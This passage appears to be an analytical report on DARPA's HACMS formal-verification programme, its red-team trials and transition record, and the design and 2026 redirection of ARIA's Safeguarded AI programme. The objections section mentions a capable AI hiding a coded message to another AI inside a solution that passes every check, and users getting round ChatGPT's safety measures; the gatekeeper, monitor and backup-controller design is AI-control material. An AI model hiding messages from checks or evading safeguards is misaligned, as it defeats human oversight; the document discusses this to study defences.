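Because GARD had a fixed end date, DARPA could change its research question without declaring the programme a failure. It could also move on without publishing how the defences had done against their targets. If SABER's red team finds that attacks work well in the field, DARPA will need defences again, and bidders answering the next manager's call for proposals will have no public scores showing which of GARD's approaches came closest to meeting its targets.

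## DARPA's HACMS programme and the passage of its results to users

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017 under a series of managers, starting with the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher. It set out to build vehicle software with mathematical proofs that whole classes of attack were impossible. Professional hackers read the defenders' source code for weeks and then tried to break in, whereas the later GARD programme tested its defences only against published attacks.

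In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) admit that formal verification, the method HACMS used, had for decades promised software without exploitable bugs and failed to deliver it. They argue that the tools had since improved. In one comparison, researchers ran old and new versions of a kind of program that many proof tools rely on, all on the same 2011 computer. The best version from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. DARPA was also persuaded that HACMS had a chance by two finished pieces of verified software, seL4 and CompCert, a compiler that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions.

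### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the computer's memory and decides what each program may do, so a bug in it can give an attacker control of everything else. seL4 is a very small kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, written at NICTA, an Australian research centre. The team spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct and nine improving the proof tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines.

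The argument has four parts:

1. A specification describes exactly how the kernel should respond to every request. If a program asks to read memory it has no permission to read, for example, the kernel must refuse.
2. A proof shows that the code never does anything the specification forbids, whatever the input. The team finished this part in 2009.
3. Further proofs show that a kernel that follows the specification keeps programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission.
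4. An automatic tool checks that the compiled machine instructions do the same as the original code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Testing can't give the same assurance. A request containing two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible forms, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, faults could remain in the start-up code, in some handwritten low-level code and in the handling of the processor's caches, which people have reviewed by hand. The proof also leaves out timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists work on timing and on a version for processors with several cores. The proof covers only the kernel, so a program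 running on seL4 can still have bugs.

CompCert shows how much the boundary between verified and unverified parts matters. In 2011 researchers reported 325 bugs they had found by feeding random programs to various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. The researchers found none in the verified middle of the compiler after six years of computing time, although all the other compilers had bugs there.

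### The red-team trials

HACMS paired military vehicles, which only a few researchers could see, with vehicles that all of them could work on. The air team's military vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and the other was a small quadcopter. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the team, which also included Boeing, NICTA, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota. Computerworld reported that the team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years.

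A red team tested the vehicles at the start of the programme and after each of its three 18-month phases. The team had the source code and all the design documents, and Fisher and her co-authors report that it had six weeks for each of the first three rounds.

| Round | Vehicles | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both, with their original software | Study the code and documents, then attack | Took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter within an hour |
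| After phase 1 | Quadcopter | Attack by radio | Failed to get in |
| After phase 2 | Both | Attack by radio, or run any program with full administrator rights in one section of the onboard computer | Destroyed the camera software in that section but could not get out of it |
| After phase 3 | Both | Attack by radio or from less critical parts on board | Found no exploitable weakness in the rebuilt software |

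In the first round, the red team told the quadcopter to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the flying. The researchers then rewrote most of the flight software in Ivory, a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender.

The second phase was a harder test because the attackers started with access to the vehicle's onboard computer. seL4 divided this computer into sections, including one for the verified code that communicated with the ground and another for the camera's ordinary Linux software. The division prevented an attacker who controlled the camera software from taking over the whole aircraft, so the engineers could protect the flight without verifying that software. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, calls this a "cyber-retrofit",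 by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

DARPA's account of the helicopter's last flights is more dramatic than the engineers'. DARPA's *HACMS* says the team was "willing to risk the lives" of two test pilots while the red team attacked. But Rockwell Collins' final technical report, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), says that the safety pilot could override the software and that the attacks followed a script. In one, a device plugged into a USB socket repeatedly sent the camera a command to fold away. In the other, Boeing altered the camera software to lead the helicopter towards a mountain outside its permitted area, and a verified "geofence" stopped it at the boundary. The engineers used only a simulator to test one safety-critical component, which determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. The six-week trials are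 better evidence of security than these flights, because the attackers in those trials could look for weaknesses themselves.

### Attacks and faults outside the proofs

The trials excluded attacks on the hardware and any that needed physical access. Jamming could still cut the radio link. The designers also assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft, so a thief with the right credentials could also crash it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider harm from commands that look harmless.

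The helicopter was only partly verified. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that its flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because of its hardware. They considered this acceptable because the computer running seL4 stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

Serious bugs also appeared where verified parts connected to other software. A faulty driver, the software that operates a device, could make the quadcopter fail under heavy load, and the team fixed it only two weeks before the phase 2 demonstration. In another case, one tool set aside 67 bytes of memory for data that a second tool treated as 300 bytes long, and the program wrote 300 zeros into the space. This was a buffer overflow, one of the bugs HACMS was supposed to eliminate. Ivory prevented such errors in code it controlled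 completely, but it couldn't check the size the other tool used.

In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), who led the seL4 research, reported that they failed.

### Why results stall

After a successful demonstration, a military technology still needs someone running an aircraft or vehicle project who wants it and has money for it, and a contractor who can build it. They need to agree before the research programme ends, because the Pentagon plans its budgets well ahead and the research team will otherwise run out of money while it waits. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes the resulting "valley of death", in which buyers want more mature technology than research agencies are willing to fund.

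The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's results reach users. Its report, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), covers 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO could not give a reliable transition rate for them because DARPA defined and recorded transitions inconsistently. For example, DARPA counted a project on keeping barnacles and algae off ships as a transition because it had gone on to further development, but GAO counted it as a failure to transition because its funding had been terminated.

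GAO then examined a random sample of ten programmes and found four factors that contributed to success:

- The armed services or commercial buyers wanted the technology.
- It belonged to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest.
- The researchers worked with the organisations that might take it over.
- The programme achieved clearly defined technical goals.

The first two mattered most and were usually apparent when a programme began. A manager can therefore do more to help transition when choosing a programme than by looking for a customer in its last year.

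The second factor also complicates the case for end dates. If results reach users more often in areas DARPA keeps returning to, an agency that always moved on would lose some of the benefit of its research. But ten programmes are a small sample, and DARPA may stay interested in areas where transition is easy.

GAO also found that DARPA left transition to its programme managers, gave them little training in it and did not regularly review their plans. DARPA mostly stayed out of the Pentagon's own transition schemes, saying that it was hard to meet their requirements within a three-to-five-year programme. GAO had reported in 2013 that those schemes usually have formal reviews to check that a technology is mature enough and in demand. This makes them a poor fit for research that is meant to be risky. GAO recommended reviewing transition plans at milestones, training managers better and sharing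 more technical data. The Pentagon replied that DARPA already had an office to help managers with transition. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

HACMS had most of the four factors. Its goals were clear, and Boeing took part from the beginning. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software with some help from the researchers. This showed that people other than the inventors could use the tools. In the last phase, the researchers studied how the methods might help other military systems, including ground robots, self-driving trucks, ships' control systems and satellites. Every study ended in a report, and some included a working demonstration.

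Demand for verified software was weaker. Fisher and her co-authors hoped military contracts would start to require proofs, so that companies would have to learn to produce them and could then apply the skill to products such as pacemakers. Congress mentioned HACMS in the defence act for 2019, but it only told the Pentagon to study such methods.

### After 2017

DARPA continued to fund this line of work through later programmes. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), which started about a year after HACMS ended, developed tools for designing security into a system from the start. Rockwell Collins, by then part of Collins Aerospace, used them on software for the army's Chinook helicopter. PROVERS, for which DARPA invited proposals in 2023, aims to let ordinary software engineers produce and maintain proofs. Collins is again a contractor. Its engineers were still working on seL4 in 2025,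 when they presented a first integration that improved security without changes to a system's existing source code (Collins Aerospace, 2025).

seL4 itself found a home outside DARPA. In 2020 its developers and several companies set up the seL4 Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, to look after the code and its proofs. The Chinese carmaker Nio has since built seL4 into its vehicles' operating system. Other users did not last. Ghost, a self-driving start-up that helped found the organisation, closed in 2024.

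The group behind seL4 nearly broke up after Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, announced in May 2021, three months before the DEF CON test, that it would stop supporting the group. CSIRO considered seL4 mature enough for others to carry on. Some of the researchers continued at the University of New South Wales, and others founded a company, Proofcraft, to maintain and extend the proofs. This was a transition of a kind, though it was prompted by the loss of funding rather than by demand from a customer.

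Other HACMS products had no foundation to support them. Public development largely stopped on the quadcopter's flight software and on eChronos, the small verified operating system on its flight computer. Unlike seL4, which was useful in many kinds of machine, the flight software suited only one quadcopter, whose parts soon went out of date.

### Fisher's return

Fisher left DARPA in 2014, around the end of the first phase, and her successors continued HACMS. She returned in October 2021 and took charge of the Information Innovation Office in May 2022, according to DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher*. She was therefore running the office when it launched PROVERS. SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher* reports that DARPA gave HACMS an award in 2023 for the most influential programme of the decade. The award is weak evidence of influence, because DARPA was judging its own work and the programme's founder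 held a senior post there.

She later worked at RAND, a policy research institute. In November 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025) reported that she would become ARIA's next chief executive, and she took over in February 2026. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme already relied on mathematical proofs before she arrived. But the chief executive approves funding for ARIA's programmes, and she was known for showing that proofs work.

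A programme manager can stay in the same field after a fixed term ends, as Fisher did. Her path could mean that a good idea kept its best advocate, or that the same people keep choosing the same approach. One way to tell is whether each new programme tackled a problem found in the last one. By this measure, DARPA seems mostly to have learned from one programme to the next. Rockwell Collins complained in its final report that tools did not fit together, and Fisher and her co-authors noted how few people could write proofs. CASE worked on the first problem and PROVERS on the second. HACMS had also passed a test that its opponents were free to make as hard as they could, as few of the other programmes described so far have done.

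The case for continuing to fund this work depends on whether buyers want proofs. The same kernel and the same main contractor appear in all three programmes. In 2017 Fisher hoped that companies would soon need proofs to win contracts, but DARPA is still paying to make proofs practical for those companies. Researchers can always name another obstacle to adoption and propose a programme to remove it. AI has since made proofs much cheaper to write, which gives DARPA, and ARIA as it turns towards cybersecurity, a new reason to try again. If military buyers still don't ask for proofs once the price has fallen, something other than cost was probably stopping them.

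## The design of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2023–2025

HACMS proved that flight software would do what its designers had specified. With Safeguarded AI, ARIA wanted proofs about what happens in the world when an AI system is in control, such as a limit on the chance that anyone is harmed. ARIA funded the programme with £59 million and planned to finish it by the end of 2027.

### ARIA's founding Act

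The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ARIA wide powers and few instructions. ARIA can do research itself or fund others to do it, in Britain or abroad, through grants, loans, prizes or shares in companies. It may give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) say the government expected ARIA to achieve only a small fraction of its goals and to get some value from the failures. They also record a commitment of £800 million and say programme managers will have "significant autonomy".

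The Act exempted ARIA from the public procurement rules of the time. The *Decision notice* from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, confirms that freedom-of-information law doesn't cover the agency either, though ARIA must answer requests for environmental information. In July 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that ARIA publishes details of everyone who receives programme funding, according to Westminster Brief's *ARIA*. Outsiders can therefore see who gets the money, but they have no general right to see the reviews in which ARIA decides whether to continue a project.

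Ministers may not dissolve ARIA until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed on 24 February 2022. Even then, they would have to consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses. This protects slow research from an impatient government, but it would also protect ARIA if it were failing. The protection is limited because the Act doesn't guarantee ARIA any money. Ministers can also order ARIA to stop a particular activity on grounds of national security. The Act limits the chief executive to two terms of up to five years each and leaves the length of programmes to ARIA.

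### From a world model to a gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist who goes by "davidad", was the programme's first director. He held a workshop in December 2023 and published the first version of his programme thesis in February 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) begins with the limits of testing. A tester can ask an AI model only a finite number of questions. A bad answer shows that the model is unsafe, but good answers to all of them prove little, because users will ask other questions.

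*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 17 researchers, gives the example of ChatGPT, whose users got round its safety measures within a day of its release although its developers had evaluated it for months. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers came to understand the theory. ARIA likewise wanted the kind of guarantees for AI that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

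Balancing an electricity grid was one of the thesis's possible demonstrations. The method would work roughly like this:

1. **World model.** Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies, how much each line can carry and what happens when a power station fails. People review every change to it, as programmers review code.
2. **Safety specification.** The people affected discuss which risks they would accept, and experts turn the result into a precise condition on what may happen in the model.
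3. **Controller.** Developers adapt a powerful AI model to run the grid. They train it to do the job well and also to have a form that suits proof.
4. **Proof.** Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification from every starting condition the model allows. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
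5. **Deployment.** The controller may run the grid only if its proof passes. After that, a monitor compares real data with the model's predictions, and a more cautious backup can take over if they diverge.

Dalrymple calls this arrangement a "gatekeeper". It limits the AI assistants in the first two steps to roughly human ability, so that people can follow and check their work. The AI that designs the controller may be far more capable than people, because the proof is supposed to make its honesty irrelevant.

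### A specification in plain words

The thesis includes an example of a safety specification. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P( for some person v: Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for everything the model leaves to chance, such as the weather and equipment faults. For each ω, the formula compares what happens with the AI in charge with what happens if the AI does nothing. There must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that anyone who would have been safe in the second case comes to harm in the first.

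The comparison avoids blaming the controller for a storm that would have hurt the same people anyway. But the formula counts a future with one injury the same as a future with a thousand, and it gives a controller that harms one person while saving ten no credit for the people saved. A controller that never does anything passes perfectly, so the programme also required better performance than existing methods.

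The time period matters too. A limit of one in 10,000 per day would allow up to a 3.6 per cent chance of at least one such event in a year, if each day's risk were independent. Choosing the number and the period requires a judgement about acceptable risk that can't be derived mathematically.

In a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) also accepted a weaker guarantee. An AI system could estimate the chance of harm by a method certain to reach the right answer eventually, given enough computing, but the estimate might be too low at any given moment. This change made the programme more achievable, but a buyer could easily misunderstand what "guarantee" meant.

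### Three areas and £59 million

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a claim that sceptics make.

| Area | The sceptical claim | The planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can specify formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | Software that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications, with a checker for proofs |
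| Machine learning | Even with a specification, it would not be competitive to train an AI system that provably meets it | A controller for a complex simulated system, with a proven limit on risk, that outperforms uncertified ones |
| Applications | Even if such systems existed, businesses would use ordinary AI instead | An organisation that runs and maintains such a system in practice |

Dalrymple changed the plan early on in response to public criticism. He had intended to fund applications last, but moved them to second, after the first theoretical work, so that users' needs could shape the tools. Research on how groups of people should agree on acceptable risks had been part of the programme's machine learning work. He moved it to the tooling work, where several academic teams could do it in the open.

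When the thesis appeared, the forum post *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* estimated that Dalrymple would have between £10 million and £50 million to spend over three years. The eventual budget was £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for proposals that April, set aside £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, for one non-profit organisation that would do all the machine-learning work. In a first phase, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Teams without first-phase money could also submit full proposals, and ARIA would choose one team from all the applicants. ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody if no proposal gave it enough confidence, and it cancelled the award later in 2025.

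ARIA set strict requirements for the organisation because it thought the research could be dangerous. A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would work for harmful specifications too. The winner therefore had to be based in the UK, with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity and society. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work, but either could set up a separate non-profit to do it.

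The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (June 2025), required applicants to secure at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. It allowed up to ten pages for the five technical questions and up to 40 for the nine organisational ones. These demands were reasonable for research that ARIA considered so sensitive, but they must have reduced the number of plausible applicants, who also needed to recruit leading AI researchers and finish the work in two years.

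### The timetable and what depended on the award

The June call included dates for all three areas:

| Date | What was due |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Applications for the £18 million award |
| Start of 2026 | Machine-learning work begins |
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation signs off the first requirements for the tooling software |
| July 2026 | ARIA reduces the applications to between two and four |
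| September 2026 | Theorists hand the full modelling and proof language to the software teams |
| August or September 2027 | The software teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance of their code |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver a working product or a real pilot, and the programme ends |

The schedule left little room for delay. A new organisation would have to approve what the software teams were going to build a few months after it was founded. Those teams would get the full language in September 2026 and have about a year to implement it. Application teams would then have three or four months with the finished software before their own deadline, though they could use early versions sooner.

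ARIA would also have to choose the applications in July 2026, two months before the theorists handed over the language. It could judge how well each team understood its customers and how good its hand-written models were, but not yet how well any team did with the complete method. DARPA's autonomous land vehicle had suffered from a similar overlap in the 1980s.

The machine-learning organisation was to supply most of what was new in the programme: the AI assistants that help experts write models, the systems that search for proofs and the methods for training controllers. The software teams needed its requirements before they could build the right connections, and the interface designers needed its assistants. Without it, application teams could still describe a problem and write models by hand, but they would have needed another way to produce an AI controller with a proof.

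Other parts of the programme could continue without the award. Theorists could design the modelling language, and programmers could build a checker that accepts proofs from any source, including AI models made by other companies. ARIA warned in its April call that it might fund no one, but the call included no alternative plan for the teams that would be waiting for the winner.

The application teams were also to write the benchmarks for the machine-learning organisation. This separated the people who built the AI from those who measured it, as IARPA does, though less completely, because the application teams would need the same AI for their own products and so had an interest in its success.

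### The thesis and Heilmeier's questions

The thesis does well on most of the questions that Heilmeier asked before starting a programme. Dalrymple sets a definite aim, to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He explains current practice and its weaknesses clearly. His new idea is to have AI do most of the modelling and proving, which had taken so much labour that formal verification was confined to small programs like seL4. The plan relied on AI becoming good enough to do this work, and it has become good enough to write the proofs.

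However, parts of the document would not meet Heilmeier's request for plain words. Dalrymple wants a modelling language whose state spaces need only be "σ-compact", and a reader from a power company would struggle to work out what the language is for.

The thesis has one good answer and one speculative answer to the question of who would care. The good answer is that operators of power grids, telephone networks and clinical trials would benefit from AI they could trust. Dalrymple set conditions for choosing among such uses, including that a use should bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year and have an existing method to compare the AI with.

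One speculative argument for the programme is that its success could change the race to build powerful AI. The revised thesis models two competitors who can each build AI with or without guarantees. It assumes people now think the safe route would take 30 years and meanwhile yield 3 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI, which makes it unattractive even if both competitors take it. In the model, a successful programme would change those beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent, and each competitor would then do best by taking the safe route, provided the other did too. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody can measure. A single demonstration on a power grid would also have to persuade governments and AI companies far outside the energy industry.

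Dalrymple only partly answers the question about risk. He warns about misuse and asks whether the UK can attract strong enough people for the machine-learning work. He was right to worry about recruitment, because so much depended on that work. But he doesn't identify the technical step most likely to fail, so readers can't tell which step ARIA should test first.

The budget and end date set the programme's cost and duration. The final exam is fairly demanding because it requires a specific demonstration in each area, but Dalrymple adds that success in any one area would make the programme valuable. By that standard, ARIA could claim success for delivering a good modelling language even if no AI system ever used it.

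The programme's midterm checks on progress were weaker. In its calls, ARIA stated when it would reduce the number of applications and how many it would keep, but it set no score that a team had to reach. The terms for theorists were looser still, as their work would be judged partly by subjective review. Machine-learning applicants had to propose their own milestones, which ARIA would then refine with the winner.

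ARIA did require those applicants to propose a measure for each of their four technical objectives, test off-the-shelf tools on it, and predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. This was better than what most of the programmes described so far had asked for. Suppose existing tools could prove 20 per cent of a set of safety properties, and the applicant expected ordinary AI progress to raise that to 50 per cent by 2027. A team that reached 55 per cent would have added very little, even though its score had nearly tripled. Such a forecast helps a manager notice when outside progress has made a project unnecessary.

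### Objections to guaranteed-safe AI

The most common objection is that a proof about a model of the world isn't a proof about the world. Andrew Dickson makes this argument in the August 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could verify that its software was free of certain faults, but no proof covered the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer.

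*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, argues that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. Suppose engineers don't know how much a heatwave will raise demand for electricity. They can let the model include any increase from 0 to 20 per cent and require the proof to hold across that range. If the real increase is 12 per cent, the guarantee still applies.

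This approach works well for uncertainties that the engineers know about. But if demand rises by 25 per cent, or a failure occurs that nobody included, the proof no longer covers what the controller does, just as CompCert's proof did not cover the parts where bugs were found. Engineers can widen the range, but proofs then become harder to find and the controller may have to keep expensive power stations in reserve.

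Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that supporters of the approach still have to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. The published reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit so that others can check them. That is an advantage for a power grid, which engineers already model in detail, but much less of one where no expert could say whether the model was right.

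Dickson also argues that any guarantees will probably cover only short periods. A design in Dalrymple's thesis partly answers this. Before the controller takes an action, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller could very probably still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately, and the previous check has shown that it can recover. A series of short guarantees can therefore protect a system for much longer. But the method needs a safe state to return to, and some decisions can't be reversed.

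A highly capable AI could also hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check, such as a controller containing a coded message to another AI system. ARIA's April call mentions proofs that a solution is correct and unique. If only one solution is possible, the AI cannot choose a version that contains a message. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, so the designers would have to add rules that select one.

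Some critics use computability theory to argue that nobody can prove a superintelligent system safe, because such a system could run any program and no general method can decide whether every possible program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that this doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, such as one that prints a sentence and stops. The objection therefore has little force against Dalrymple's plan, which would train controllers whose safety can be proved and reject the rest.

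Defining harm is a harder problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once. The programme avoided much of this difficulty by favouring applications that scientists understand well and can predict. Engineers can specify limits on voltage and blackouts for a power grid, but a general-purpose assistant advising millions of people could do harm in ways that nobody knows how to formalise. Success on a grid would therefore show that guarantees are possible for some useful AI systems, but would be weak evidence that they are possible for such an assistant.

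A gatekeeper also can't restrain an AI system that someone else deploys without one. Dalrymple answers that AI with guarantees could help defend society against such systems, for instance by making infrastructure harder to disrupt. The defenders would then need world models that include a hostile AI's possible attacks, which are much harder to list than the ways a power line can fail.

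## The change of direction in Safeguarded AI, 2025–2026

ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award in the autumn of 2025 without choosing a winner. By summer 2026, Safeguarded AI had a new director and a new thesis, and its priority had become defending software against hackers. ARIA kept the programme's £59 million budget and its end date of December 2027.

### The cancelled award

ARIA had spent more than a year looking for an organisation to do the machine-learning work. In August 2024, ARIA (2024) asked for "very lightweight" expressions of interest from possible founders and from companies that might help them. It ran a first funding round in spring 2025, set a deadline of 1 October for full applications, and planned to tell applicants the result on 17 November.

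In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, David Dalrymple explained why there would be no award. He had told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select nobody. Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who agreed too. Dalrymple did not say when these conversations took place.

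His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, showed the same trend. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's help, so a dedicated team was worth much less than when he had planned it.

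This was a judgement about present prospects, the kind a funder needs to make to avoid lock-in. But the only account of it comes from the people who made it. Dalrymple had worried from the start about attracting strong enough candidates, and a weak set of applicants could also have led him to expect no winner. He did not discuss the applicants' quality in the interview.

Cancelling cost ARIA little, because it had committed only the £1 million for the first phase. The applicants probably lost more. They had to write long proposals and seek £3.6 million in promises from other funders, and ARIA also hoped for written commitments from researchers willing to join. If five teams shared the first-phase money equally, each got £200,000. Teams that entered later got nothing. ARIA's interview and funding pages don't show how many teams applied or what they raised. No applicant seems to have described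 the experience publicly, and those who may want ARIA funding again have a reason not to.

### Where the money and the teams went

ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. The tools were originally meant for proving properties of AI that controls physical systems, such as power grids. Dalrymple now wanted them to cover software, computer chips and groups of AI agents as well.

| Work | Teams | What happened |
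|---|---|---|
| Theory of the modelling language | 22 | Contracts unchanged |
| Software platform and interfaces | 3–6 planned | Continued |
| Social, legal and economic questions | 6 | Continued |
| Machine learning | Up to 5 in the first phase | Cancelled before the main award |
| Applications | 9 in the first phase | First phase continued, second phase cancelled |

ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list from September 2026, marks at least seven of the theory projects as closed and at least 11 as active. The closed projects probably ended as planned, because ARIA had said that the new direction changed no tooling contracts. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the platform teams shared £14.2 million and faced a go/no-go decision after their first year. That decision would have fallen around the middle of 2026, but ARIA's programme pages don't report the outcome.

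The application teams lost the most because ARIA dropped the July 2026 selection that would have led to second-phase money for finished products. ARIA let all nine projects run to their scheduled end and said it might extend a few that had done exceptionally well. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that Oxford would lead two of these. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled their work mathematically. It is still working with industrial partners but can no longer compete for the second-phase money.

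ARIA explained that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The applications, such as controlling a power grid, were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI, in which customers would get a controller with a proof instead of a general-purpose chatbot. This would greatly reduce the risk only if developers kept the underlying model to themselves, because people who wanted to misuse an openly available model could use it directly.

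The published budget figures are hard to reconcile. The £18 million for tooling, £14.2 million for the platform teams and £20 million for a new cybersecurity call total £52.2 million, which leaves under £7 million for 22 theory teams, six social-science teams, nine application teams and the first machine-learning phase. Some of these sums may overlap, or ARIA may have spent less than it announced.

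### The handover to Ammann

Ammann took over as director in April 2026, and Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann had founded Principles of Intelligence, an organisation that brings together researchers from AI, neuroscience and physics, and had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began. According to ARIA, she had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple.

The handover, which ARIA presented as "fresh leadership", is a poor test of whether a newcomer finds it easier to cut inherited work, because Ammann had helped shape the original programme and was in the conversation when Rowstron suggested stopping the award. The move towards cybersecurity also started before she took charge. In the November interview, Dalrymple said his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and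 air traffic control.

### The two theses compared

In May 2026 Ammann published a second programme thesis.

| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Testing can't show that a powerful AI system is safe | AI writes software faster than people can check it |
| What the programme builds | A gatekeeper that lets AI act only with a proof | A toolkit with which many AI agents produce verified software, designs and models |
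| Source of the AI | Existing models, adapted by a new non-profit with £18 million | Models that companies develop anyway |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids | Cybersecurity, with physical systems later |
| Hoped-for effect | Agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers | A society that is harder to damage |
| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

Ammann keeps much of the mathematics, including the explicit world models, the machine-checked proofs and the limit on harm compared with doing nothing. She also keeps the monitor and the backup controller for physical systems, and the condition that a mature application should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

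In the second plan, though, the tools are mainly for AI agents rather than for human experts writing models with AI's help. The agents do most of the writing, and a small human team decides what they should prove and checks the assumptions. Ammann therefore wants a database that accepts a new statement only if a proof comes with it. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would keep failed attempts so that other agents could learn from them. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of most business databases.

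She also wants the database to store certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves the size of a disturbance, x, every second. The function V(x) = x² then falls to a quarter of its value each second. Someone who confirms that V always shrinks this way knows that every disturbance will die out, without simulating them all. Nobody could write V by hand for a system as complicated as a power grid, so AI would train a small neural network to serve as V.

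The second thesis is more open about how much the plan relies on AI companies. Dalrymple had wanted proofs to make an AI system's honesty irrelevant. Ammann still doesn't want anyone to trust the agents blindly, but she writes that their usefulness depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. One open question she lists is whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

The programme's final test of success has become vaguer. Ammann defines success, in the narrow sense, as "credible proof points" on important systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. She adds that if the programme succeeds, its most important applications will be ones other people build after it ends. That may well be true of a good toolkit, but it also means a disappointing result in December 2027 would not count as failure.

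The largest change is in the programme's purpose. In April 2025 ARIA described its aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead. Verified software could help a country withstand attacks by AI, but it would not stop anyone from deploying a dangerous system.

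### The cybersecurity call

Ammann makes the case for the new priority in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. She argues that AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must then install each repair on old systems that can't easily be switched off, and attackers can use the time this takes. A proof could rule out a whole class of bugs at once, as HACMS did for parts of a helicopter's software. Ammann compares the effort needed to the work that prevented the millennium bug.

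ARIA opened the £20 million call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" with £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify software, and one red team with £2–3 million to attack the results. No organisation can do both. The first projects were due to start on 1 September and finish by the end of November 2027. They work in eight-week sprints:

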